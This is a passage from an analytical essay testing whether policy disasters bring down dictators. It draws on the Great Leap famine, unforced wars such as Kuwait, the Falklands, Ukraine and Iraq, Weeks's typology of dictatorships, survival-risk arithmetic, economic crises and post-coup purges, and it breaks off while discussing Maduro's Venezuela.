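Officials' false reports and concealment explain more of the disaster. The inflated harvest reports of 1958 led Beijing to set high quotas, cut the area under grain and increase exports. Officials also hid the deaths once they began. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, local leaders covered up the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of it only on 24 October 1960.

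The decisions after Lushan are much harder to blame on officials' silence, because Mao had known since 1958 that the Leap was starving people and that fear was driving officials to extremes. Bernstein concludes that Mao wilfully ignored what he had learned. When Peng criticised the false reports, Mao punished him, which frightened the other officials further, and they went on reporting high yields. A few did report shortages in 1959, but Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they reported that all was well.

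Leaders put supplying the cities and exporting grain to pay for industrial equipment ahead of feeding the villages, which is the clearest sign that they accepted some harm to villagers. They could expect taking this grain to cause some hunger, and after 1958 Mao could expect some deaths, but this does not show that he expected tens of millions. The more deaths he foresaw, the less the famine counts as an error on his own terms, though it was a policy disaster either way.

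### Retreat and recovery

The government began to retreat in the summer of 1960. After learning about Xinyang, Mao sent colleagues to inspect the countryside and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report to him, apparently because he did not trust his officials. Liu Shaoqi spent about two months in his native Hunan in early 1961 and found how false the reported yields had been. Beijing then lowered the quotas, imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain, and sent millions of workers back to the farms. Families could cook their own food again and grow sweet potatoes for themselves.

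Fan and colleagues estimate that famine deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961, although villagers kept less grain on average in 1961 than in the three years before. Relief on the scale of 1961 could have saved millions of people if it had come a year earlier. The state took almost 30% of the harvest in 1960 but only about 10% in 1965. It never went back to the old quotas, and China has had no famine since. The Party corrected its worst policy without giving up power, which is evidence against the idea that a tyrant's mistakes keep growing until the regime falls.

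Mao's standing did suffer. In early 1962, at a conference of about seven thousand officials, he faced the kind of criticism nobody had dared to make since Lushan. Liu, who had heard peasants call the famine three parts natural and seven parts man-made, took charge of much of policy. Outside Party meetings, officials played down the number of deaths and blamed bad weather and corrupt local leaders. Meng and colleagues describe a campaign that let peasants punish those leaders.

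Mao recovered his power in 1966 by launching the Cultural Revolution, in which he mobilised students and workers against Communist Party officials. Liu lost his posts and died in detention in 1969. Red Guards, the campaign's young militants, seized and beat Peng Dehuai, who died in custody in 1974. Mao remained leader until he died in 1976, and the Party still governs China.

The famine did little to threaten the regime because its victims lived in scattered villages, most were children or old people, and militiamen kept the hungry from reaching the cities. Soldiers, officials and city workers, who were best placed to overthrow Mao, had a better claim on the grain, so the rules that made the famine so deadly also protected the government. In Meng and colleagues' example, the city has 134 tonnes of grain whether or not the harvest fails.

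The Great Leap Forward therefore supports the first two premises of the self-destruction argument and counts heavily against the third, about how often disasters bring tyrannies down. It is only one case, and Mao might have fallen if a foreign army had invaded in 1960 or his own army had sided with Peng. But the deadliest famine in history reduced his influence for only about four years, and he then destroyed the colleagues who had repaired the damage.

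## Wars that rulers should not have started

Mao's government hid the famine from most of the world, and much of the evidence stayed in Party archives for decades. A ruler who starts a war cannot hide a mistake for that long, because the enemy's army gains by exposing it. Wars are also easier to count than most policy disasters, so researchers can compare how different kinds of dictators fare.

An unforced war is one that a ruler starts without facing an attack, even though the information available at the time suggests that it will severely harm the ruler's own country. The second condition is hard to judge because we now know how the wars ended. Suppose ten rulers each start a war that they have an 80% chance of winning. About two will lose, and historians may call those two reckless, although they took the same gamble as the eight winners. A ruler who starts a war with a 20% chance of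 victory and wins has made a worse decision than any of them, but will probably be honored for it.

Egorov and Sonin list several wars that look like unforced errors in hindsight, including Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and the invasions of Kuwait and the Falkland Islands. They concede that there were arguments for each decision at the time. Russia is the weakest example, because Nicholas ordered his army to mobilise but Germany declared war. Still, Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, had warned him in a February 1914 memorandum that war with Germany could end in revolution.

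Somebody predicts disaster before almost every war, so one accurate warning is weak evidence that the ruler should have foreseen the outcome. It is stronger evidence if the person who gave it offered reasons that the ruler could have checked.

### Weeks's four types of dictatorship

The political scientist Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) examines which dictatorships start conflicts, and the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) covers which ones lose wars. Weeks sorts dictatorships into four types by whether the leader faces a domestic audience, meaning insiders strong enough to remove the leader, and whether the people who matter are civilians or military officers. The table follows the account of the 2014 book that Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) give in an exchange with Weeks in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*.

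| Type | Who can remove the leader | Example | Starting disputes, compared with democracies | Losing wars, compared with democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian insiders | Soviet Union under Khrushchev | About as often | About as often |
| Junta | Military officers | Argentina in the early 1980s | More often | No clear difference |
| Boss (civilian background) | Nobody | Saddam Hussein | More often | More often |
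| Strongman (military background) | Nobody | Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt | Most often | More often |

Bosses and strongmen are personalist rulers, while machines and juntas are institutionalised autocracies. In Weeks's theory, leaders weigh the benefits of victory, the losses from fighting, the consequences of defeat for themselves and their chances of winning. Personalist rulers keep more of the spoils and have less to fear from defeat, and their frightened advisers mislead them about their chances of winning. Officers are more willing than civilians to use force because they tend to doubt that diplomacy will work and because the armed forces gain from a military build-up.

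The comparison of disputes covers 1946 to 1999. A dispute is any case in which one state threatens or uses force against another, and most disputes never become wars. Weeks's figures for wars cover 1921 to 2007. Koning (2022) reports in *Why Putin is Losing* that, in these figures, personalist dictators lost 56% to 73% of the wars they started, while democracies and constrained autocracies lost 26% to 28%. The lower range probably leaves out juntas, which lost three of their eight wars.

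These figures are better evidence than the growth figures for the first premise of the self-destruction argument, because losing a war that one started is a clear failure. But a ruler can lose often without misjudging anything. Suppose a ruler values victory at 1 and defeat at −0.2, because the police will keep the ruler in power anyway. A war is then worth fighting whenever the chance of victory is above one in six. A leader whose colleagues would punish defeat might value it at −2, and a war is then worth fighting only if the chance is above two in three. Even if both had the same, perfectly accurate information, the first leader would lose far more wars. An article at Good Authority, a site where political scientists comment on the news, attributes the losses to dictators taking bigger risks because they can crack down on opponents if the fighting goes badly.

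Radtke's *War is Bad Advice* tested the other explanation, bad advisers, using data on 2,052 defence ministers. Personalist regimes were more likely to have advisers who were the leader's cronies or feared the leader, and countries with such advisers were more likely to be involved in conflict. This fits the dictator's dilemma, but it does not show that bad advice caused the conflicts. A ruler who wants a war might choose cronies because they will not object.

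### Objections to the typology

Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers, argued that a powerful audience can push a leader into war. Suppose a general has a 70% chance of losing power to fellow officers if the country stays at peace, but is safe if he wins a war. If he has a 40% chance of winning, and defeat means certain overthrow, war lowers his risk from 70% to 60%. Starting the war is his best chance of keeping power, even though he will probably lose it. A strongman who has no need to fear his officers has no reason to take this gamble.

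Goemans and Alexandre Debs had already proposed a different theory of which dictators fight, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. They argue that leaders make concessions more readily when the outcome has little effect on their hold on office and when losing office has mild consequences. Dictators who expect prison or death if they fall will therefore risk war rather than concede. Debs and Goemans report that their theory predicts which types of dictatorship get into wars, so it competes with Weeks's explanation of much the same pattern.

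Goemans also questioned the statistics. Weeks's data have a row for every pair of countries in every year, in each direction, so 100 countries would make 9,900 rows a year. Each country has only one type of government, however, and counting so many rows can make a result look more certain than it is. Weeks replied that distance, trade and shared interests between two countries are among the best predictors of conflict, and that leaving them out would have been a worse mistake. Goemans also objected that a country's type of government changes too slowly to explain why it went to war in 1938 and not in 1933. Weeks accepted that later work should add factors that change over time.

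Alexander Downes pointed to countries where civilians govern but cannot control the army. In 1931 Japanese officers started a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders. In 1967 Nasser's military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him, shortly before Israel defeated Egypt. On this account, Weeks's data are wrong to class Nasser as an unconstrained strongman, and the disaster came partly from a rivalry between Nasser and Amer in which each side kept information from the other. Weeks answered that Japan counts as a junta by 1937, whoever was prime minister, because its leaders needed the army's support to stay in office. She agreed that Nasser is hard to classify and that divided power might produce even worse judgements than rule by officers alone.

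Alex Weisiger found the evidence on juntas the least convincing. Imperial Japan fought four of the juntas' eight wars, and Weeks counts only one of those four, the Pacific War, as a defeat. Counting the war in China and the 1939 border war with the Soviet Union as defeats too would give juntas five losses in eight wars (63%). Treating Japan's four wars as one lost war would give them three in five (60%). Either rate is as bad as that of personalist rulers. Weeks conceded that the result rests on few cases.

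Weisiger's second objection is that the four types leave out most dictatorships. The types cover 2,053 country-years in the data, while new or unstable regimes account for 1,475 and other stable regimes, such as the Gulf monarchies, for 1,446. Many of these other stable regimes might count as machines. More than 60% of the machine country-years come from communist states, which may have been cautious because they believed history was on their side. But Weisiger's preliminary check suggested that the result came mainly from the non-communist machines.

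None of this overturns the contrast between machines and personalist regimes, but a country can change from one type to the other. Weeks classes China after 1976 as a machine, and Dan Reiter inferred in 2016 that China was unlikely to start a dangerous dispute over Taiwan. If Xi Jinping's purges have left nobody able to restrain him, Weeks's theory now implies the opposite.

### Saddam Hussein and Kuwait

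Iraq was deeply in debt when its eight-year war with Iran ended in 1988. Saddam accused Kuwait of pumping so much oil that the price fell and of stealing oil from a field on the border. His troops invaded on 2 August 1990 and took the country within two days.

Saddam doubted that the United States would fight a war over Kuwait if it meant heavy casualties. A week before the invasion, he told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that her society could not accept 10,000 deaths in one battle. Glaspie told him that Washington took no position on border disputes between Arab states. He therefore had some reason to expect protests and sanctions rather than a military response, but little reason to be sure of it.

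Saddam Hussein planned the 1990 invasion of Kuwait with a few relatives and trusted commanders, so the senior officers who might have warned him against it did not get the chance. He carried it out with the Republican Guard, the force that protected his regime. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, later said that he learned of the invasion only afterward. By his account, he then warned Saddam that Iraq would lose a war with the United States, and Saddam dismissed him.

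Saddam's decision to stay in Kuwait is easier to judge than his decision to invade. The United Nations gave him until 15 January 1991 to withdraw. By then the United States had sent about half a million troops, and Egypt and Syria, which he might have expected to stand aside, had joined the coalition against him. Most of this was on television news. He could have left with his army intact, but he stayed, apparently still believing that a bloody ground battle would break American resolve. The coalition bombed his forces for more than five weeks and then drove them out in a ground campaign that lasted 100 hours.

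Retreating without a fight might have been dangerous at home, so even this may have been the kind of gamble for survival Goemans describes. But Saddam's later conduct suggests that he did not fear his own side much. When revolts broke out after the defeat, surviving Republican Guard units crushed them. His coup-proofing had worked, and he ruled for another twelve years. Iraq paid reparations for invading Kuwait for more than two decades, partly under the governments that replaced him.

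### Putin and Ukraine

In July 2021 Vladimir Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. He invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the first columns heading for Kyiv included riot police, who were equipped for crowd control rather than combat. He seems to have expected a short campaign and little resistance.

Foreign experts also overestimated the Russian army, and American officials warned that Kyiv might fall within days. But they did not share Putin's view of the Ukrainians' loyalties, and neither did some Russians. Three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had worked on the Russian general staff, wrote in a Moscow newspaper's military supplement that Ukrainians would fight and that there would be no quick victory. His reasons included the size of the country and the state of Russia's stocks of precision weapons.

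Egorov and Sonin write that Putin ignored public and private advice from military and foreign-affairs experts unless it fully supported the war. His inner circle apparently did not object. Three days before the invasion, Putin had the members of his Security Council stand up one by one on television and support recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stumbled over his answer and Putin corrected him. Any member who doubted a wider war had good reason not to say so.

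*Putin's Inevitable Invasion* (2022) attributes Russia's invasion of Ukraine to personalist dictatorship, which puts few limits on the ruler's decisions and makes his misconceptions worse. It adds that such regimes stagnate after a period of good economic performance, which tempts rulers to start a war as a diversion. Russia's economy had grown little since 2013. But a ruler who wanted a diversion would want a war he could win, so this motive does not explain how Putin misjudged the odds.

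Two weeks into the invasion of Ukraine, Koning wrote, Putin had committed over 95% of the forces he had gathered, and his only significant gain was the city of Kherson. Columns of vehicles up to 60 kilometres long had stalled for lack of fuel and repairs. Police had arrested nearly 13,800 protesters, and some commentators thought the costs of the war might eventually end Putin's rule. Koning also cited Weeks and the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who were more cautious, noting that control of the security services and large oil reserves made Putin stronger than most dictators in his position.

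So far the cautious view has held up better. The worst challenge to Putin came in June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow. He called it off within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. In March 2026 the war was in its fifth year, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, and Putin was still in power. That month Egorov and Sonin wrote that the outcome was still uncertain. They also claimed that every comparable war of conquest in the past hundred years had ended in the aggressor's defeat, but North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is an exception.

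Even if Russia keeps the land, the war has defeated some of Putin's aims. He had demanded that NATO stop expanding, but Finland and Sweden have since joined. Almost a million Russians left the country in the first two years of the war. The war has probably also left him less well informed. According to *The Putin Myth*, virtually all independent Russian media closed or moved abroad in the months after the invasion. The authorities had already closed Memorial, the country's oldest human-rights group, in December 2021.

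Defeat may not end Putin's rule. *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interview on the Russian news site Meduza, reports that personalist leaders who have held office for twenty years, as he has, are most likely to leave power by dying, and that the regime survives their death about 80% of the time.

### The Argentine junta and the Falklands

The Falklands War is a hard case for the view that unchecked power causes such blunders, because no single person ruled Argentina. The commanders of the army, navy and air force had governed together since 1976, and they could remove a president. In December 1981 they replaced General Roberto Viola with General Leopoldo Galtieri. On 2 April 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it had long claimed.

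Jorge Anaya, the navy's commander, was the war's strongest advocate. According to several histories that Goemans cites, Anaya backed Galtieri for the presidency on condition that he act on the islands, and the junta decided on 6 January to go ahead. This rules out the popular explanation that the generals invaded to distract the public from a large protest in Buenos Aires on 30 March, since the plan was almost three months old by then.

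Goemans thinks Galtieri feared his colleagues. Of 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 38% lost it irregularly, for example in a coup. About three-quarters of that group faced severe punishment, usually exile. Weeks replied that Argentina's recent military presidents had mostly escaped punishment. She added that members of the junta had wanted to take the Falklands before they came to power, so fear had not created the wish. On either account, the men who could have stopped Galtieri favoured the war.

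Argentina's junta expected Britain to protest the invasion of the Falklands and then negotiate. Weisiger argues that this was a reasonable expectation. In secret talks, British officials had offered to give up the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and had expressed frustration that they would not. Retaking the islands would also mean landing troops thousands of miles from home with no base nearby. Weeks accepts that one can make a rational case for the invasion, but argues that civilian rulers in the same position would have been more likely to take the claim to the United Nations, where many countries supported decolonisation, and would have paid more attention to British politics than to the size of the garrison. The junta itself chose diplomacy in its dispute with Chile over the Beagle Channel in the same period, which is evidence against a general preference for force.

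On the evening of 1 April, President Ronald Reagan telephoned Galtieri to warn him that Britain would fight and that the invasion of the Falklands would damage relations with the United States, but the fleet was already at sea. The junta had planned to act later in the year but brought the date forward after a confrontation on South Georgia in March. Waiting would have helped Argentina, because Britain was planning to sell or scrap some of the ships it later sent.

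Egorov and Sonin call Argentina's defeat in the Falklands War highly predictable, which seems too strong. Argentine aircraft sank six British ships, and several more survived only because the bombs that hit them failed to explode. *Dubious Battles* (Arquilla 1992) argues that leaders from Louis XIV to Saddam Hussein started wars they went on to lose because they did not properly understand conflicts between land and sea powers, an explanation that does not depend on the type of government.

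Shared power made the mistake harder to correct. When US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to arrange a withdrawal in April, he complained that other officers could veto whatever Galtieri accepted. The Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, after about 650 Argentines and 255 British servicemen had died. Galtieri's fellow generals forced him out within days. The armed forces, discredited and divided, allowed an election in October 1983, and a civilian president took office that December.

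This sequence fits the self-destruction argument, but the regime's leader had to answer to others. Weeks found that such leaders are much more likely than personalist rulers to lose office after a defeat. Argentina's generals could remove their leader for losing the war, while nobody in Baghdad could do that to Saddam.

### The American invasion of Iraq

An elected government may be able to start an unforced war, just as a council of officers can. President George W. Bush justified the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 by saying that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

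Here the people who knew better were free to speak, and several did. The State Department's intelligence bureau put its doubts about the nuclear claim in writing in October 2002. United Nations inspectors were working in Iraq and asked for more time. In February 2003 Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told senators that occupying the country would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, publicly dismissed the estimate, and the government sent far fewer. Shinseki retired that summer at the normal end of his term. Congress, which is supposed to check the president, had already authorised the war by large majorities.

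Misjudged wars are common under many kinds of government. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started wars won more than 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. Most nineteenth-century governments were not democracies either, so dictatorship cannot explain the fall. Records also vary among democracies. *Political Regimes and Institutional Design as Factors in War* (Lytvyn and Demchenko, 2026) examines 59 wars between 1919 and 2020 and finds that countries with parliamentary governments were the most frequent winners, particularly when they were democracies. Parliamentary and presidential systems did not differ significantly in how likely they were to start a war. The study leaves out wealth and alliances, which may account for some of the victories.

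Egorov and Sonin treat Iraq as an exception because the invasion went to plan militarily and never threatened stability in the United States. The first reason doesn't do much to set Iraq apart, since Saddam's invasion of Kuwait also went to plan. In both cases the disaster came from the leader's mistaken expectations about what would happen afterwards. A better argument for treating Iraq as an exception is that nearly all wars since 1945 began with a dictatorship's decision.

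The other difference is what happened afterwards. Bush won re-election in 2004, before most voters had turned against the war. In 2006 they gave the opposition control of Congress, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, left office. Two years later they elected Barack Obama, who had spoken against the invasion before it began.

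## How often disasters bring rulers down

American voters took five years to remove the party that started the Iraq war from both Congress and the White House. The subjects of a personalist ruler cannot vote him out, but according to the self-destruction argument, disasters remove such rulers anyway, often enough that no tyranny lasts. Testing this third premise requires knowing how often disasters happen and how often they end the rule of whoever caused them.

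### Ceilings and yearly risks

Disasters create a yearly risk that a tyranny will fall, but they do not set a maximum length for its rule. A regime that has survived this risk for a hundred years may survive it for another hundred. Old age limits how long one person can rule, but not how long a regime can last if it can find successors.

Suppose disasters strike in 5% of years and 30% of them bring down the ruler. The yearly risk of being brought down by a disaster is then 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, and the chance of lasting n years is 0.985 to the power n. The table compares this case with three others. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

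| Years with a disaster | Disasters that end the rule | Yearly risk | Half have fallen within | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 46 years | 22% | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 231 years | 74% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 0.3% | 231 years | 74% | 5% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.06% | 1,155 years | 94% | 55% |

The two middle rows are identical because surviving disasters helps a ruler as much as avoiding them. A dictator with bad judgement and an effective police force can last as long as one who rarely makes mistakes.

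The result also depends on whether one counts the fall of the ruler, the regime or autocracy itself. In the data described earlier, about 45% of changes of autocratic leader ended the regime, and fewer than 25% led to democracy. If those proportions applied to a 1.5% yearly risk of losing the ruler, it would take about 102 years for half of the regimes to fall and more than 180 years for half of the countries to become democracies. The proportions cover leadership changes of every kind, including peaceful deaths, so a ruler's fall after a disaster may end the regime more often.

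An average yearly risk of falling can also understate how many tyrannies last. Suppose half of all tyrannies have a yearly risk of 3% and the other half a risk of 0.1%, for an average of about 1.5%. If every tyranny had that average risk, 22% would last a century. In the mixed group 48% would, nearly all of them from the low-risk half. A few dictatorships could therefore be very unlikely to fall even if the historical record is full of short-lived ones.

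### Losing a war

Military defeat is the best-studied disaster, because wars have dates and usually have losers. Researchers estimate whether defeat raises a leader's hazard, meaning the risk that a leader who is still in office loses it in the next period. If defeat raised a dictator's yearly risk from 8% in peacetime to 24%, for example, the risk would triple, but about three in four such dictators would still be in office a year later.

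Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, found that between 1919 and 1999 defeat in war shortened autocrats' time in office, while the outcome of a war had little effect on how long democratic leaders stayed in power. Debs and Goemans explain the difference by how leaders are replaced. Where a challenger has to use violence, a leader's safety depends on military strength, which a lost war can destroy, whereas an elected leader does not need an army to stay in office.

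Weeks compared types of dictator and found that those who answered to nobody were much more likely to stay in office after a defeat. Reiter and colleagues report that in Weeks's data, leaders of juntas lost office after defeat at about the same rate as leaders of democracies and of civilian machines.

Part of this disagreement could come from grouping different kinds of autocrats together. Suppose 100 autocrats lose wars. Of the 40 who answer to a party or an officer corps, 60% fall, and of the 60 who answer to nobody, 15% do. If 33 fall in total and only 10 would have fallen in peacetime, autocrats as a group look very sensitive to defeat, although defeat barely affects those who answer to nobody.

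*War Outcomes and Leader Tenure* (Croco and Weeks, 2016) considers whether people could blame each leader for the war and whether institutions could remove them. The idea of blame comes from *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco, 2011), which counts leaders as culpable if they were in charge when the war began, or if they took over midway and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Leaders often change during wars. A presentation on leaders' culpability for the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, describes data on 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders, which implies roughly a hundred mid-war changes of leader.

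Croco and Weeks studied all leaders who fought wars since 1945 and found that a war's outcome affected the tenure of culpable democratic leaders and of culpable dictators who were vulnerable to removal. The outcome made no clear difference for less vulnerable dictators, whether or not they were to blame. This supports Weeks on the rulers who matter most to the self-destruction argument. But the finding depends on how well vulnerability was measured, and a ruler's true position may become clear only in a crisis.

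Studies of how rulers are punished at home can also understate how dangerous war is to them. When a foreign army overthrows a ruler, no one at home has punished him, but his tyranny has still ended. Foreign armies ended the rule of Hitler, Pol Pot and Idi Amin of Uganda.

Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971. The next year he expelled tens of thousands of people of Asian descent, who ran much of the country's trade and industry, and the economy shrank for years. He survived this and repeated plots by his own officers. In October 1978 his troops crossed into Tanzania, and he announced that he had annexed the land they occupied. According to some accounts, he was trying to distract a mutinous army or cover up a mutiny that had spilled over the border. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, mobilised militia and reservists, drove the Ugandans out and then invaded Uganda. Qaddafi sent Libyan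 troops, but they could not stop the advance. Kampala fell in April 1979 and Amin fled, eventually to Saudi Arabia, where he died in 2003.

Amin's fall is one of the clearest cases of a ruler bringing himself down, though Ugandans gained less from it than they might have hoped. Milton Obote, the president Amin had overthrown, returned to power after a disputed election in 1980, and the civil war that followed killed at least 100,000 people.

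Gamal Abdel Nasser lost a war more quickly than Amin did but stayed in power. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a morning and took the Sinai peninsula within days. More than 10,000 Egyptian soldiers died. Nasser resigned on television on 9 June, but huge crowds demanded that he stay, and he withdrew the resignation the next day. Historians disagree about how far the ruling party organised the crowds, but the grief seems to have been largely real. Nasser's regime had taken land from rich owners and given it to peasants, and Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) count Egypt after 1952 among the military-led dictatorships that redistributed wealth.

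Weeks and Downes, who disagree about whether Nasser was an unconstrained strongman, also explain his survival differently. Weeks argues that Nasser had little to fear because he controlled the security forces. Downes argues that he survived only by purging his rivals in the military, including Amer, his military chief. Amer was arrested on suspicion of planning a coup and died in custody in September 1967. The government called his death a suicide, but his family disputes this. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya agreed to replace the income Egypt lost when the Suez Canal closed. Nasser died in office in 1970, with firmer control of the army than before the defeat.

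The two men also differed in how far the enemy advanced, which had little to do with institutions. Israel stopped at the canal, while Tanzanian troops continued past the border. Saddam also kept power in 1991 after an enemy halted far from his capital, with much of his Republican Guard intact. A defeat seems to be most dangerous when it destroys the force that protects the ruler. An enemy may not attempt this, and is much less likely to if the ruler has nuclear weapons. A ruler who has them, such as Putin or Kim Jong Un, can lose a war abroad with little fear that foreign troops will reach the capital.

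According to Downes, the military removed 260 of the 501 leaders in one data set who lost office irregularly and whose manner of exit is known. Yet the officers closest to a ruler may have reasons to stay loyal after a disaster. Sudduth (2020) argues in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* that insiders who supported a war hesitate to replace the leader when it goes badly, because they would then be blamed for it. Middle- and low-ranking officers, who do the fighting and had no part in the decision, have more reason to act against the ruler.

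In Portugal, Marcelo Caetano inherited a dictatorship and three colonial wars in Africa from António Salazar. In April 1974 a movement of mostly captains and majors overthrew him in a day, and the country held free elections the following year. The disastrous wars did bring down the dictatorship, but only after 13 years, when the regime was already more than four decades old.

### Hunger and economic collapse

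Economic disasters are more common than lost wars but less closely linked to a ruler's fall. In *Why Recessions Don't Start Revolutions*, Pei and Adesnik (2000) examined 93 economic crises in 22 Asian and Latin American countries since the Second World War. They found that the severity of a crisis, measured by inflation and falling output, was unrelated to whether the regime collapsed. Dictatorships usually responded to a crisis with more repression. One-party regimes survived all ten of the crises they went through.

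Ten survivals in ten crises is weak evidence that crises rarely bring down one-party regimes. If each crisis had a one-in-four chance of doing so, ten straight survivals would still happen about 6% of the time. One-party regimes are mostly institutionalised autocracies, so we can learn little from their record about rulers whom no party constrains. Ending the count soon after each crisis would also miss slow effects, such as the decades of stagnation that preceded the fall of the Soviet Union.

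More recent work examines when crises endanger rulers. Krishnarajan's dissertation, *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, calls the relationship "conditional". Krishnarajan's 2019 article finds that crises make irregular removal more likely in autocracies with little income from natural resources, and that the effect fades as that income rises. A ruler with oil money can keep paying soldiers when tax revenue falls. Pavlova's dissertation on financial crises finds that their effects depend on the type of crisis, and that an autocracy's institutions can either protect it or lead its elite to defect sooner.

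*Why Economic Crises Do Not Always Topple Autocrats*, a post on the blog Regime Mechanics, contrasts Turkey with Romania. The Turkish lira lost about 80% of its value between 2018 and 2023 and inflation passed 80%, but Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won the 2023 election. Romania's decline before 1989 was much shallower, yet its regime fell within days. Turkey is a loose comparison because its opposition can compete for votes and Erdoğan could have lost. Romania is more telling because Ceaușescu outlasted the worst of the hardship he caused by exporting food and rationing heat for most of the 1980s to pay off foreign debt. He fell after neighbouring communist governments had collapsed, when Moscow would not help him and the army changed sides.

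North Korea's army did not change sides during the famine of the 1990s. The country lost its subsidised trade with the Soviet Union around 1990, and Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, died in July 1994. Floods ruined the 1995 harvest, and hunger lasted until about 1998. Estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred thousand to over three million. In *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, Goodkind and West (2001) estimated between 600,000 and a million deaths, or roughly 3% to 5% of the population. A later estimate that used the 2008 census is lower.

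No ruler could have prevented the floods or the end of Soviet aid, but the government could have bought food. Haggard and Noland (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, report that it cut its commercial grain imports as foreign aid arrived, in effect using the aid to save money, and bought fighter aircraft from Kazakhstan in 1999. By the standard used here, a good part of the famine was therefore a policy disaster. Kim Jong Il, the founder's son, may not have seen it as an error, because he apparently valued the aircraft more than the food.

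Kim had several advantages over a ruler facing an angry capital. The state gave priority to soldiers, officials and the residents of Pyongyang, while the industrial towns of the north-east suffered most. People needed permits to travel, and few could learn how bad things were elsewhere. Those who might have rebelled spent their days looking for food, and many survived by trading in illegal markets, which the government tolerated when it could not replace them. Officials blamed the weather and foreign sanctions. Foreign aid kept the ration system partly working. After rumours of a plot in a north-eastern army corps in 1995, the government disbanded the unit. Kim ruled until he died in 2011, and his son took over.

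Fewer rulers would survive if hunger fell on the people best placed to remove them, but Kim's government, like Mao's, fed those people first.

### When power passes to one person

The self-destruction argument would be stronger if personalist regimes were shorter-lived than others. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that whether they are depends on who launched the regime. Military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones. When one person gathers power, military-led regimes last longer and party-led regimes fall sooner.

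A likely reason is that officers tend to split over whether to stay in government, and they have military careers to return to. A leader who dominates the other officers can end the quarrel. A ruling party already has ways of settling quarrels and choosing successors, and a dominant leader weakens these. If this pattern holds in China, Xi Jinping's concentration of power makes him safer from his colleagues but shortens the Communist Party's expected time in government.

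Geddes and colleagues also find that a regime is especially likely to face a crisis when a dictator who has concentrated power dies. Caplan identified the same weak point in totalitarian regimes. It does not depend on the ruler making mistakes, but it does not help people while the dictator is healthy.

How a regime ends affects what comes next. Collegial dictatorships tend to negotiate their way out of power, and democracy usually follows. Personalist rulers often fight to the end, which may be one reason their countries are less likely to become democratic after they fall. According to the review of Geddes and colleagues' book in Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, about a third of autocracies end with a coup and about a quarter with an election. A coup mostly requires soldiers who dislike the ruler and have a chance to act, with or without a disaster.

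### What a failed challenge does

Surviving a disaster changes a ruler's position and sometimes strengthens it, which calculations with a constant yearly risk ignore. A failed coup reveals which officers were disloyal and gives the ruler an excuse to remove others who were merely independent. People who stayed neutral see what happened to the losers, which can deter them from joining a later attempt.

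Nasser's removal of Amer followed this course, as did Erdoğan's response to the attempted coup of July 2016. Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and a large share of the country's generals, and the following year he narrowly won a referendum that abolished the post of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. *Leader Survival and Purges after a Failed Coup d'État* (Easton and Siverson 2018) finds that leaders who purge after surviving a coup attempt tend to stay in office longer. This may be partly because leaders strong enough to carry out a purge were already more likely to survive.

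The odds would be very different if surviving one disaster made the next less dangerous. Suppose the first disaster has a 30% chance of ending the rule, and each disaster survived halves the risk from the next. The chance of surviving every disaster, however many there are, would be 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.925 and so on, or about 51%, so about half of such tyrannies would never fall to a disaster.

A purge also leaves the ruler with worse advice. If it halves the chance that a disaster brings the ruler down but doubles the frequency of disasters, the yearly risk of losing power stays the same. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

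### Maduro's fall

Venezuela is the most recent test of how much economic damage a ruler can survive. In the eight years after Nicolás Maduro became president in 2013, the economy shrank by about three-quarters, a collapse with few equals in peacetime. Falling oil prices started it and American sanctions made it worse, but the government also caused damage by controlling prices, printing money and neglecting the state oil company. Prices rose by more than 100,000% in 2018, according to the central bank. Nearly eight million people left the country.

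Maduro kept the generals on his side by giving them control of food distribution, ports and mines, where they could make money from the shortages. Emigration removed many of the people most likely to protest, and their remittances helped feed the relatives who stayed. In April 2019 the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to rise, but only a few soldiers did. In July 2024 the opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations, which showed its candidate winning by a wide margin. Maduro declared himself the winner, and his government arrested about 2,000 people.

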